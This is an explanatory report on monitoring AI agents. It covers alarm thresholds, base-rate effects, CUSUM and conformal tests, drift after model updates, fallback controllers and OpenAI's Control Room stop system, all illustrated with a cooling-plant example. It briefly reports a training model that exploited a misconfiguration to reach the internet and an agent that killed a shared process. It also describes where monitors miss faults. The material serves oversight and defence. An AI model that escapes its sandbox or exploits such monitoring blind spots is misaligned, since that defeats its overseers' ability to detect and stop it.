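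This arrangement allows monitoring across requests without giving the provider a permanent copy of the data. The customer's security team has to investigate alarms, because nobody at Anthropic can read the conversation and judge whether an alarm was real. Similarly, NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, although it can pause some conversations automatically and alert a business customer's security team.

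Neither arrangement includes the contractor's valve records. The cooling company would still have to collect those itself and match them to the AI provider's report, which may be difficult if the report leaves out the text that triggered it.

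## Setting alarm thresholds and limiting false alarms

Once an operator has a session's records, a detector has to determine whether they are unusual enough to call a person. Written rules settle some cases outright. For the rest, the detector compares the session with past ones, usually in four steps:

1. Engineers reduce each past session to a few numbers, called features, such as its tool calls, its running time and the data it sent.
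2. An algorithm fits a model of how these features vary across normal sessions. The simplest model is an average and a standard deviation for each feature. More elaborate models also capture how the features move together.
3. The detector scores each new session by its distance from the model.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose sessions in the example cooling plant average 20 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 5. A session with 40 calls is four standard deviations above average. The algorithm can calculate that distance, but someone has to decide whether it justifies waking an engineer.

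### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly detection*, a widely used survey, distinguish three types of anomaly, and each requires a different comparison.

- *Point anomaly.* One observation is unusual compared with all the others. For example, a session makes 400 tool calls.
- *Contextual anomaly.* An observation is unusual only in its circumstances. The agent runs every pump at full speed, which is routine on a hot afternoon but strange at three in the morning with the servers idle.
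- *Collective anomaly.* Several observations are unusual together, although each would pass alone. Thirty consecutive sessions make about 27 tool calls each. About 8% of normal sessions make more than 27 calls, so one such session means little, but thirty in a row suggest that something has changed.

A detector that measures only pump speed will miss contextual anomalies or raise an alarm every hot afternoon, so it also needs data on the time, the weather and the server load. For software agents, the most important context is often what the user authorised, which is much harder to measure.

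### Why most alarms are false when real cases are rare

Suppose the cooling plant's monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. With one abnormal session among the day's 10,000, it raises an average of 0.99 real alarms and 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100 false ones. Its precision is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%.

If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each alarm, the plant needs about 25 hours of work a day to find one real case. Precision is low because normal sessions outnumber abnormal ones so heavily, and raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change it. In general,

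precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of sessions that are abnormal (the base rate), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

People tend to ignore the base rate, *π*, when they judge how likely an alarm is to be real, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion record needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson wrote that "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

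Axelsson assumed his base rates rather than measuring them, and his argument about staff rests on judgement, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. An operator should therefore ask about a monitor's false-alarm rate before its detection rate, and check whether the false-alarm rate is per session, per tool call or per some other unit. At the plant, a rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions gives one false alarm every ten days, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 tool calls, at 20 calls a session, gives two a day.

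### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more abnormal sessions through. For example, suppose a monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal sessions and on 4 for abnormal ones.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
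| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10 | 82% | 8% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1 | 61% | 38% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 40% | 80% |

The best row depends on what mistakes cost. If checking an alarm costs $20 and missing an abnormal session costs $1,000 on average, the 0.1% setting is the cheapest of the four, at about $400 a day. If a miss costs $100,000, the 1% setting is cheapest, even though over 99% of its alarms are false. This calculation assumes that engineers check the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted. An operator might therefore start with the number of alarms that staff can investigate properly, then find the detection rate that number allows. If that rate is too low for the hazard, changing the threshold won't fix the problem, and the operator needs a better signal or a physical safeguard.

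Adding a second reviewer can improve precision without raising the threshold, which is one reason operators put monitors in layers. Suppose a reviewer in the plant checks the original monitor's roughly 101 daily alarms and passes on 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 0.94 real alarms and 5 false ones a day, so precision rises from 1% to about 16%. The overall detection rate falls slightly, to 94%.

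The 5% figure has to describe the sessions that the reviewer actually receives. If the developer measured it on ordinary sessions, it applies here only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the first monitor's. They may well not be. A harmless session that looks suspicious to one monitor, such as an authorised security test, may look suspicious to the next for the same reason. If the reviewer passes half the false alarms, 50 remain each day and precision stays below 2%. (Monitors can also share blind spots, so that both miss the same abnormal session.)

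### What one company found when it reviewed its alarms

Published precision figures for agent monitors are scarce. Snowflake, a cloud data company that is developing such a monitor for its customers, published one in 2026 from its own internal data. This is a vendor's figure, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

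| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case was real. Snowflake warns that these findings don't show accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The review also can't measure the detection rate, because it covered only flagged sessions.

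Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack step by step, including defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The model's confidence in a finding was a poor guide to whether the work was authorised. The detector had found actions that would be alarming in most contexts, but it lacked the context that made them acceptable.

A companion post from Snowflake reports results from giving the detector more of that context. Over three weeks, the detector analysed about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's systems by attacking them. It found potentially risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts once it accounted for the authorised scope of their tests. In a separate trial, it analysed about 12,000 records of work by ordinary engineering staff and flagged three people. One case was a real problem in which an agent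 had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two involved software development that looked like network mapping.

One real case out of three and 21 out of 610 aren't comparable, because the first figure counts people and the second counts sessions. Snowflake also reports that its deployed system now processes about 18,000 records of agents' work a day and flags under 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. That is a manageable number of alarms, but a high threshold can easily produce a low flag rate, so the flag rate means little without a detection rate.

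The same caution applies to Salesforce. According to the third-party notes *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, its security staff reduce about 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts that need action.

Operators can learn a lot from their false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returned to Axelsson's argument and proposed that researchers analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. Snowflake's false alarms fell into a handful of recurring types, although the base-rate formula treats false alarms as unrelated. If 40 of the cooling plant's 100 daily false alarms came from one scheduled calibration job, giving the detector the maintenance schedule might remove most of them. Exempting the job from monitoring would also remove them, but the monitor would then miss a real fault in the job.

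### Detecting a slow change

A threshold on single sessions is poorly suited to detecting a collective anomaly. Suppose a fault in the cooling plant raises the average from 20 tool calls per session to 27. A common rule raises an alarm when a session is more than three standard deviations above the original average, which here means more than 35 calls. After the fault, only 5.5% of sessions exceed 35 calls, so the rule takes about 18 sessions on average to raise an alarm.

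The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up small excesses instead of judging each session separately. After session *n*, with *x*ₙ tool calls, it calculates

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *μ* − *k*),

starting from *S*₀ = 0, and raises an alarm when *S*ₙ exceeds a limit *h*. Here *μ* is the normal average, 20. The allowance *k* is the excess that the test forgives in each session, and it stops ordinary variation from accumulating. A usual choice is half the shift that the operator most wants to catch, so an allowance of 2.5 suits a rise of about 5 calls. The max operation returns the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, so a long quiet period can't build up credit that hides a later rise.

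With *k* = 2.5 and *h* = 25, a session with 20 calls lowers the sum by 2.5, and a session with 27 calls raises it by 4.5. If every session made exactly 27 calls, the sum would reach 22.5 after five sessions and 27 after six, triggering the alarm. Real sessions vary around 27, but the average delay is still about six sessions. At the plant's pace, that is under a minute, compared with more than two and a half minutes for the three-standard-deviation rule.

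A faster test is no improvement if it merely raises more false alarms. SAS, in its software documentation, describes the usual way to check, which is to choose *h* and *k* by the average run length, meaning the expected number of observations before the test signals. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. The approximate run lengths for the plant, assuming independent sessions that follow a bell curve, are:

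| Actual average of tool calls | Sessions until CUSUM fires | Sessions until the three-standard-deviation rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no change) | 930 | 740 |
| 22.5 | 38 | 161 |
| 27 | 6 | 18 |
| 35 | 2.6 | 2 |

For the rise to 27, CUSUM is better on both counts, with about 11 false alarms a day instead of 13 to 14. Both tests in the table detect only increases. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the more familiar figure of one false alarm in about 370 observations for a two-sided three-standard-deviation rule. A two-sided CUSUM with the same settings would average about 465 observations per false alarm.

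The gaps between false alarms vary widely around these averages. SigmaXL simulated a CUSUM set to average 370 observations between false alarms, and the median was only 255. An early false alarm therefore doesn't prove that the test was set up badly.

CUSUM loses its advantage when one session is extreme. A session with 45 calls adds 22.5 to the sum, which isn't enough to trigger an alarm if the sum starts at zero, whereas the three-standard-deviation rule triggers one immediately. The plant could run both tests and accept up to about 24 false alarms a day, or raise both limits to stay within its false-alarm budget.

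CUSUM is also sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the normal average is 21 and the operator has set *μ* to 20, the time between false alarms falls from about 930 sessions to 200. A stream that mixes different jobs can hide a change. If filter maintenance accounts for 2% of sessions and is the only job that has gone wrong, a rise of 7 calls there raises the plant's overall average by only 0.14. The operator would need a separate sum for each type of job.

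### Conformal thresholds and their guarantee

The false-alarm rates above depend on the bell curve, and counts of tool calls often have a longer upper tail than that. A conformal threshold avoids the assumption by comparing each new score with the scores of past normal sessions, known as the calibration set. For a calibration set of *n* sessions, the detector calculates

*p* = (1 + number of calibration sessions that score at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1),

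and raises an alarm if *p* is no greater than the false-alarm rate *α* that the operator has chosen.

Suppose there are *n* = 999 calibration sessions and the target false alarm rate *α* is 0.1%. The alarm then sounds only if the new session scores higher than all 999. If the new session is normal, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 1,000, so its chance of ranking first is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit on false alarms holds for any scoring method, even one that assigns scores at random and so detects almost nothing.

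The guarantee is also only an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the real false-alarm rate with any one set can be higher. With 999 calibration sessions and *α* at 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that the real rate is above 0.3%, which would mean more than 30 false alarms a day in the plant instead of 10. With 99,999 sessions, the real rate would almost certainly be between 0.07% and 0.13%.

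The guarantee also doesn't cover detection, which abnormal sessions in the calibration set can ruin without anyone noticing. To get one false alarm a day, the plant needs *α* = 0.01% and at least 9,999 calibration sessions. One session in 10,000 is abnormal, so a set of that size has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If that session has the highest score, its score becomes the threshold, and the monitor will miss every abnormal session that scores lower. Collecting more sessions doesn't help, since the number of abnormal ones grows in proportion. Engineers can instead read the few dozen highest-scoring sessions and remove any that prove abnormal.

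The ranking argument also assumes that the calibration sessions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable, as with shuffled cards. Sessions from a working plant usually aren't exchangeable, because a calibration set from January is a poor guide to the cooling load in July. Neighbouring sessions also resemble each other, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that dependence within a stream of data undermines exchangeability. Even where the long-run average holds, the alarms may come in bursts, with none for nine days and a hundred on the tenth.

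### Drift after a model update

Drift is a change over time in the data a monitor receives or in what those data mean. Seasons and new equipment cause it gradually, while an update to the agent's model can cause it suddenly. Such an update also breaks exchangeability, because the calibration sessions came from a different agent.

Suppose a new model checks its work more often, which harmlessly raises the plant's average from 20 tool calls to 23. The three-standard-deviation rule still fires above 35 calls, but its false alarms rise from 13 or 14 a day to about 82. CUSUM fires roughly once every 26 sessions. These alarms are correct, since the average has changed, but they will continue until an engineer updates the baseline.

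An update that makes the agent more efficient is more dangerous, because the monitor misses more faults while raising fewer alarms. If the average falls to 17 calls per session, false alarms drop to fewer than two a day. But if a fault adds 15 calls to a session, the rule now catches 27% of those sessions, down from half. An operator who watches only the number of alarms would probably think the monitor had improved. A test that looks for decreases in the average as well as increases would detect the change.

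Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. For a monitor, this means storing the model's version with every session and keeping a separate baseline for each version. An operator who rents a model needs the provider to announce updates, or at least to report the version in use.

A new version has no past sessions for calibration, so the operator can first run it on recorded tasks, with no control over real valves, and calibrate on those sessions. At the plant's pace, 999 sessions take about 2.4 hours, though recorded tasks won't reproduce everything that live ones contain. Until the new baseline is ready, the operator has to rely more on written rules such as "never close the valve while the standby pump is off", because they don't depend on how many tool calls are normal.

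If the detector refits itself every night, a slow fault becomes part of the baseline. A worsening fault that adds 0.1 calls a day to the average would raise it from 20 to 27 in 70 days, but the change at each refit would be almost zero. Keeping an older, reviewed baseline for comparison solves this, but legitimate changes then trigger more alarms. Agents that learn during use make the problem harder, because they have no clear version numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest treating every change that such a system makes to itself and retains as a new version that needs requalification. That would be demanding for an agent that updates its memory in every session, so the operator would have to decide which changes are large enough to count.

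### Why laboratory results often don't carry over

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines why so few organisations used machine learning to find unknown network intrusions, despite years of promising research. It argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything unfamiliar as suspect.

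They identified several features of intrusion detection that make this worse. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic varies enormously. Suitable public data are scarce, which makes sound evaluation difficult. There is also a "semantic gap", because a score can show that activity is unusual without showing that it is an attack.

All of these difficulties apply to AI agents, some more strongly. A general-purpose agent may invent a new way to do a routine job, so its normal behaviour could vary more than network traffic. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that coding agents on customers' computers set off detection rules written for human intruders, because the agents install software and try one approach after another when something fails.

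A session can also fail without looking unusual. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run agents reliably, argue that conventional log-based detectors can't adequately catch failures specific to agents, such as a plan built on invented facts. In one of their examples, an agent investigating the cause of a fault stops too early and reaches the wrong conclusion, even though every step runs normally. They define an anomaly as an event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. Because this definition depends on outcomes, a detector that measures how unusual a session is can only approximate it.

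There are good replies to Sommer and Paxson, including their own. To make machine learning useful for security, they recommended a narrow target, a clear account of the threat, and close study of what the detector's findings mean. A monitor for one agent that runs one cooling plant has a much narrower target than one for all the traffic on a university network.

Agents have also changed two of the conditions. An operator can run an agent thousands of times on test tasks and record the results, which makes normal data less scarce. A language model can now also read a flagged session, compare it with the user's request, and explain what looks wrong. That narrows the semantic gap, but Snowflake's review suggests that much of it remains. Its detector also used language models, yet people judged 92% of the flagged sessions to be authorised work. Information about permission was often missing from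 the log, so a better model reading the same log wouldn't find it.

### When normal examples aren't enough

Sommer and Paxson's argument is practical, so better engineering might overcome it, but a mathematical limit is harder to overcome. In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a detector trained only on normal data can get close to the best possible error rate, whatever the abnormal data turn out to be.

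They proved that it can't in general, mainly because normal and abnormal sessions can overlap. Suppose that 10% of the plant's normal sessions and 60% of its abnormal ones produce identical records. Any detector has to treat all of these sessions the same way. If *α* is now the share of all sessions that are abnormal, accepting them misclassifies a share 0.6*α* of all sessions, and flagging them misclassifies a share 0.1(1 − *α*). Accepting is therefore better only when *α* is below 1/7. But neither *α* nor the 60% can be estimated from normal sessions alone, so collecting more of them will never show which choice is better.

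Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when no input could be both normal and abnormal. This result applies to detectors from a family of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as normal, provided that for any input at least one detector in the family would flag it. Intuitively, a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and nothing in the examples shows whether a gap contains normal sessions that haven't happened yet or abnormal ones. For standard fully connected neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital logs of limited length meet that condition, but there are so many possible logs that meeting it provides little practical reassurance.

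Their paper also contains positive results, including that detection is learnable for images when the abnormal ones differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis to a measure that needs no threshold, the probability that a detector ranks a random normal input as more normal than a random abnormal one. Impossibility results hold for this measure too, so they don't merely result from choosing a bad threshold.

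Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are more pessimistic than practice warrants. Fang and colleagues require that a number of training examples stated in advance suffice for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker standard, in which the number can depend on the case and the algorithm keeps collecting examples until it has enough. They prove that even under this standard, a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee that detection is possible, which disproves a conjecture in the earlier work. Several additional assumptions do make it possible.

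The easiest assumption to picture is that normal and abnormal inputs are separated by a minimum distance *τ*. The detector accepts a new session if it lies within *τ* of any recorded normal session, and flags everything else. If the assumption is true, the detector never accepts an abnormal session, and it raises fewer false alarms as more normal sessions are recorded. If the normal inputs also fit within a region of known size, the operator can calculate in advance how many recordings are enough.

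That number may be impractical. If a session has 10 features and each ranges over ten times the distance *τ*, the region divides into 10 billion cells of width *τ*. At 10,000 sessions a day, the plant would need over 2,700 years to put one session in each. Real sessions cluster in a tiny part of the region, so the practical requirement should be far smaller, but the calculation shows how adding features can increase the number of sessions a detector needs.

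Another assumption that works, together with a smoothness condition, is that any point between two normal points is also normal. Pump speeds in the plant might satisfy it, but valve positions wouldn't if fully open and fully closed are both normal and half-open means the valve has jammed. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data happen to have helpful properties like this.

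Some misconduct by agents is harder to distinguish from legitimate work than others. The record of a session that mines cryptocurrency probably looks very different from that of any session that flushes a filter. But a session that sends data to a thief may look almost the same as one that sends a backup to a contractor, and Snowflake's false alarms suggest that such close resemblances are common. In those cases, a new signal that separates the two, such as a list of approved destinations, helps an operator more than a better algorithm or more recordings.

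The theorems are consistent with the conformal guarantee, which limits false alarms but not misses. An operator can control the false alarm rate using only normal sessions. To estimate the miss rate, the operator has to assume something about abnormal sessions or deliberately produce some.

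## Responding to an alarm and reporting it

Most of the cooling plant's alarms are false, so whatever the operator does about them will mostly interrupt normal work. A response is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm that the response would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the response. The plant's original monitor has a precision of about 1%, so a response has to prevent more than 100 times its own cost. If handing the pumps to the fallback controller wastes $20 of electricity, the operator can justify it whenever a real fault would cost over $2,000. Cutting the plant's computers off from the network might stop $5,000 of work, which only a fault costing more than $500,000 would justify. With a second reviewer that raises precision to about 16%, those figures fall to about $125 and $31,000.

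The operator can set a more drastic response for alarms that are stronger evidence of a problem. For example, a violation of the valve rule is much stronger evidence than an unusual number of tool calls.

### Seven responses and their costs

| Response | Suitable for | Cost if the alarm is false | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Weak or ambiguous signs | Storage and some privacy, but no lost work | Records from just before the alarm, which a rolling buffer would soon overwrite |
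| Slowing the agent | An unusual volume of commands | Late maintenance | The requested and actual time of each command |
| Withdrawing credentials | Access beyond the task | The session fails, along with any job that shares the credential | What the credential could reach, every use of it, and the time of withdrawal |
| Pausing for approval | An action that can wait | An engineer's time and an idle agent | The pending action, the session so far, and who approved or refused it |
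| Handing over to the fallback controller | A physical process that can't wait | Wasted energy and cancelled maintenance | Sensor readings and both controllers' commands around the switch |
| Isolation | Signs that the agent has reached other systems | Every job that needs the network stops | Open connections and working memory |
| Shutdown | Serious harm under way, or loss of control | All work in progress, plus the time to restart | The model version, its environment, the disks and, if possible, working memory |

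The rows run roughly from mild to drastic, but operators shouldn't try them in order. If a script is copying customer records to an unknown address, the operator should withdraw its credentials before turning on extra logging. For the plant's pumps, a handover may be less disruptive than a pause, because the fallback controller keeps the servers cool until an engineer can respond.

The strongest responses can destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, and deleting a sandbox deletes its files. Investigators may not be able to recreate the lost evidence by running the AI system again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems that participants raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026. An operator who has time should therefore copy the relevant state before shutting anything down. In case there isn't time, the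 operator should send telemetry to a separate machine as the agent works.

Workshop participants also warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent, because it can use several tools and connected services. Withdrawing the agent's credentials for all of them may be more effective. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, recommends listing those credentials before any incident. He also recommends a decision tree that covers what the operator can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

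Credentials are most useful for containment when they are narrow. Withdrawing a key that all the plant's scripts share stops the healthy jobs along with the faulty one, but if each session has its own key, the operator can stop just one session. Poor records can also make the response too broad. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that operators who can't determine the scope of an incident may suspend far more of the system than necessary.

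Operators can also pause an agent in several ways. UK AISI's *Control Channel*, which documents software for testing AI models, describes separate commands to drain a task (start nothing new, but let work in progress finish), pause it, resume it or cancel it. The pause command has an option to hold work in progress too. In the cooling plant, draining would suit a session halfway through flushing a filter, because freezing it might leave the main valve closed. Draining would be a poor choice for a session that is sending out data, because it would let the transfer finish.

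A mistaken pause does much more harm if the agent can't continue afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running agents that reviews the whole trajectory. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for companies that build on its models, describes a stricter system in which customers have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. OpenAI also advises them not to retry the blocked work automatically. A false alarm late in a long session could therefore waste hours of work.

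### The deadline rule

A response only prevents harm if it takes effect in time. The condition is

*t*(detect) + *t*(review) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm).

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff could investigate while the training run was still under way.

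Those 18 minutes compare well with the review time of OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents, which SecurityBrief New Zealand reports reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. If an agent worked for three hours, its first action could go unreviewed for three and a half hours.

But 18 minutes would be too slow for the cooling plant. Suppose the agent turns the data hall's fans down too far, and the air starts warming by 1 °C a minute from 24 °C. If the servers' limit is 32 °C, the operator has eight minutes to act. By the time the engineer opened the alert, after 18 minutes, the air would be at 42 °C.

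A thermometer can detect this fault much faster than a monitor that has to interpret an agent's reasoning. If it reports every 30 seconds and the alarm is set at 26 °C, it detects the fault within two and a half minutes. If the air takes another two minutes to stop warming once the fans speed up, three and a half minutes remain for review. An engineer in the control room might finish the review in that time, but one asleep at home almost certainly wouldn't.

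The whole path has to meet the deadline even when it is slower than usual. If the time it takes is normally distributed, with a mean of six minutes and a standard deviation of two, it will exceed eight minutes about 16% of the time. The plant should therefore hand over to the fallback controller automatically and have the engineer review the decision afterwards. Participants in the NIST workshop raised a similar concern about AI agents generally, warning that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

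Even when people have time to review an alert, the operator must decide what happens if nobody answers. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a default of halting the flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. With detection taking 15 minutes, a harmful process could still run for 45 minutes.

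The default also makes false alarms more disruptive when staff are busy. At the 3.4% precision that Snowflake found in its own review, unanswered alerts would halt about 28 legitimate processes for each harmful one. OpenAI's precision may be much better, since its alerts pass through several layers first, but it would need to stay high for this policy to be tolerable.

### Simplex and the recoverable region

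Control engineers have worked on automatic handovers for decades. The best known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well and normally runs the system
- a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify thoroughly
- decision logic that checks the system's state and switches to the fallback controller when necessary

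Sha argues that a system can use a complex component without depending on it for safety. One of his examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller designed for that aircraft and a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because waiting until the system crosses a safety limit is too late. Sha therefore uses a recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can bring the system back to normal without crossing a safety limit. The decision logic switches when the system is about to leave this region.

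In the cooling plant, the region depends on both the air temperature *T* and its rate of warming *r*. Suppose the decision logic checks the thermometer every *s* minutes, the fallback controller needs *d* minutes to stop the warming, and the thermometer may be wrong by *e* degrees. The agent can stay in control until the next check only if

*T* + *r*(*s* + *d*) + *e* ≤ 32 °C.

With *s* = 0.5, *d* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the switch has to trigger above 29 °C if the air warms by 1 °C a minute, and above 26.5 °C if it warms by 2 °C a minute. At 28 °C, therefore, the plant can recover from the slower fault but not the faster one, even though 28 °C is safe for the servers. The agent might also speed up the warming between two checks, so *r* should be the fastest warming it could cause in that time, not just the latest measurement.

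For systems with many interacting variables, Sha uses a function that behaves like stored energy:

*V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*.

Here *x* lists how far each measurement is from its normal value, and *P* is a matrix of weights. Engineers choose *P* so that *V* always falls while the fallback controller is running. They then find the largest *c* for which every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is within the safety limits. If the fallback controller takes over while the system is in this set of states, the system can't leave the set, because leaving would require *V* to rise. The calculation relies on a reasonably accurate model of the equipment, and Sha's version assumes that the equipment responds roughly linearly.

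The fallback controller determines how much freedom the AI can have. If new fans let the plant's fallback stop the warming in one minute instead of two, the agent can stay in control up to 30 °C. With a slow or weak fallback, the decision logic has to intervene early, which leads to more unnecessary interventions.

Returning control to the agent needs its own condition. If the agent regained control as soon as the air cooled to 28.9 °C, the plant might alternate between controllers every few minutes. The operator could instead require that the air fall below 25 °C and that an engineer confirm the cause.

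Aviation has turned this idea into a standard, F3269, which ASTM International published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and broadened in 2021 to cover aircraft systems more generally. It sets out methods for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of a complex function. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a limit, and a switch passes control from the complex function to a recovery function. Developers need strong evidence that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function work, but they don't need the same evidence for the complex function. This is attractive for AI because nobody knows how to verify a large neural network as thoroughly as a simple controller.

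A similar but older design, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, supervises human pilots. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. It takes control only when the pilot has almost run out of room to recover. Waiting this long keeps false activations rare, which matters because pilots would distrust a system that often took control during normal low flying. The system can wait this long only because engineers know very accurately how an F-16 pulls up.

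Neither design protects against hazards outside the limits it checks. For example, the plant's fallback controller could keep the air at 24 °C while one of the agent's scripts sent maintenance records to a stranger.

### Why a software agent often has no safe fallback

Simplex is hard to apply to an agent that writes software, because there is usually no simple, verified program that can take over and write the same code, even badly. Stopping the agent instead isn't always safe. If it is moving customer records between two databases, an abrupt halt may leave some records in both and others in neither.

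A data leak can leave much less time to respond than overheating does. Air in the data hall takes minutes to heat up, whereas a script can send a gigabyte of data over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about eight seconds. A review after the fact comes too late to stop the transfer, and switching to a fallback controller cannot undo it.

The idea of a recoverable region can still help. For software, it could mean the set of states in which the operator can undo everything the agent has done. An agent that writes a script inside a sandbox stays within the region, because the operator can restore an earlier snapshot, but one that deletes the only copy of a file or emails a customer has left it. The switching condition then becomes a rule that the agent needs approval before its first irreversible action.

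Operators can make more of an agent's actions reversible. For example, they can give it a copy of a database and apply its changes to the original only after review, or delay its outgoing emails by ten minutes. Both measures slow the agent down even when it behaves well. They also depend on someone correctly identifying which actions are reversible, and a file edit that looks harmless may trigger another program that does something permanent.

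### Stopping work at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its research workloads, on 9 November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job obtains a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it also needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to run.
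2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request. Control Room then refuses the job's later requests for model output.

OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes often. A stop command built into each experiment would work only if every team installed it correctly, while the inference engines share a small number of code paths.

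OpenAI's system can take up to 35 seconds to end model output after a stop instruction because it temporarily stores permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to intervene. They belong to *t*(act) in the deadline rule, so slow detection or review can still make the whole response too late.

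Control Room also stops only the model. The underlying research process may continue after it loses permission, but without further model output. Stopping the model prevents an agent from planning its next step, but a script it has already started could keep running. In the cooling plant, this mechanism wouldn't reopen a closed valve, and its maximum delay would exceed the 30-second deadline to start reopening it.

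If Control Room becomes unavailable, it fails closed: the inference engines refuse every request. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that this rule already applied to frontier research and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. Failing closed makes sense for research, where the usual result is delay, but a plant that refused all commands after a fault might overheat its servers, so it has to switch to its fallback controller.

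CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent tests of Control Room, how often it has terminated jobs, or how many false alerts have led to interventions. Without those figures, outsiders can judge the design but not how much legitimate work it disrupts in practice.

OpenAI applies less control to requests from outside customers, which its documentation divides into three groups. If the customer's software preserves the conversation in one of several supported ways, OpenAI monitors the requests and can block further work. If requests reach the same interface without the conversation being preserved in one of these ways, OpenAI monitors them and offers optional alerts, but does not automatically stop the work. This system does not monitor requests sent through the older Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks apply.

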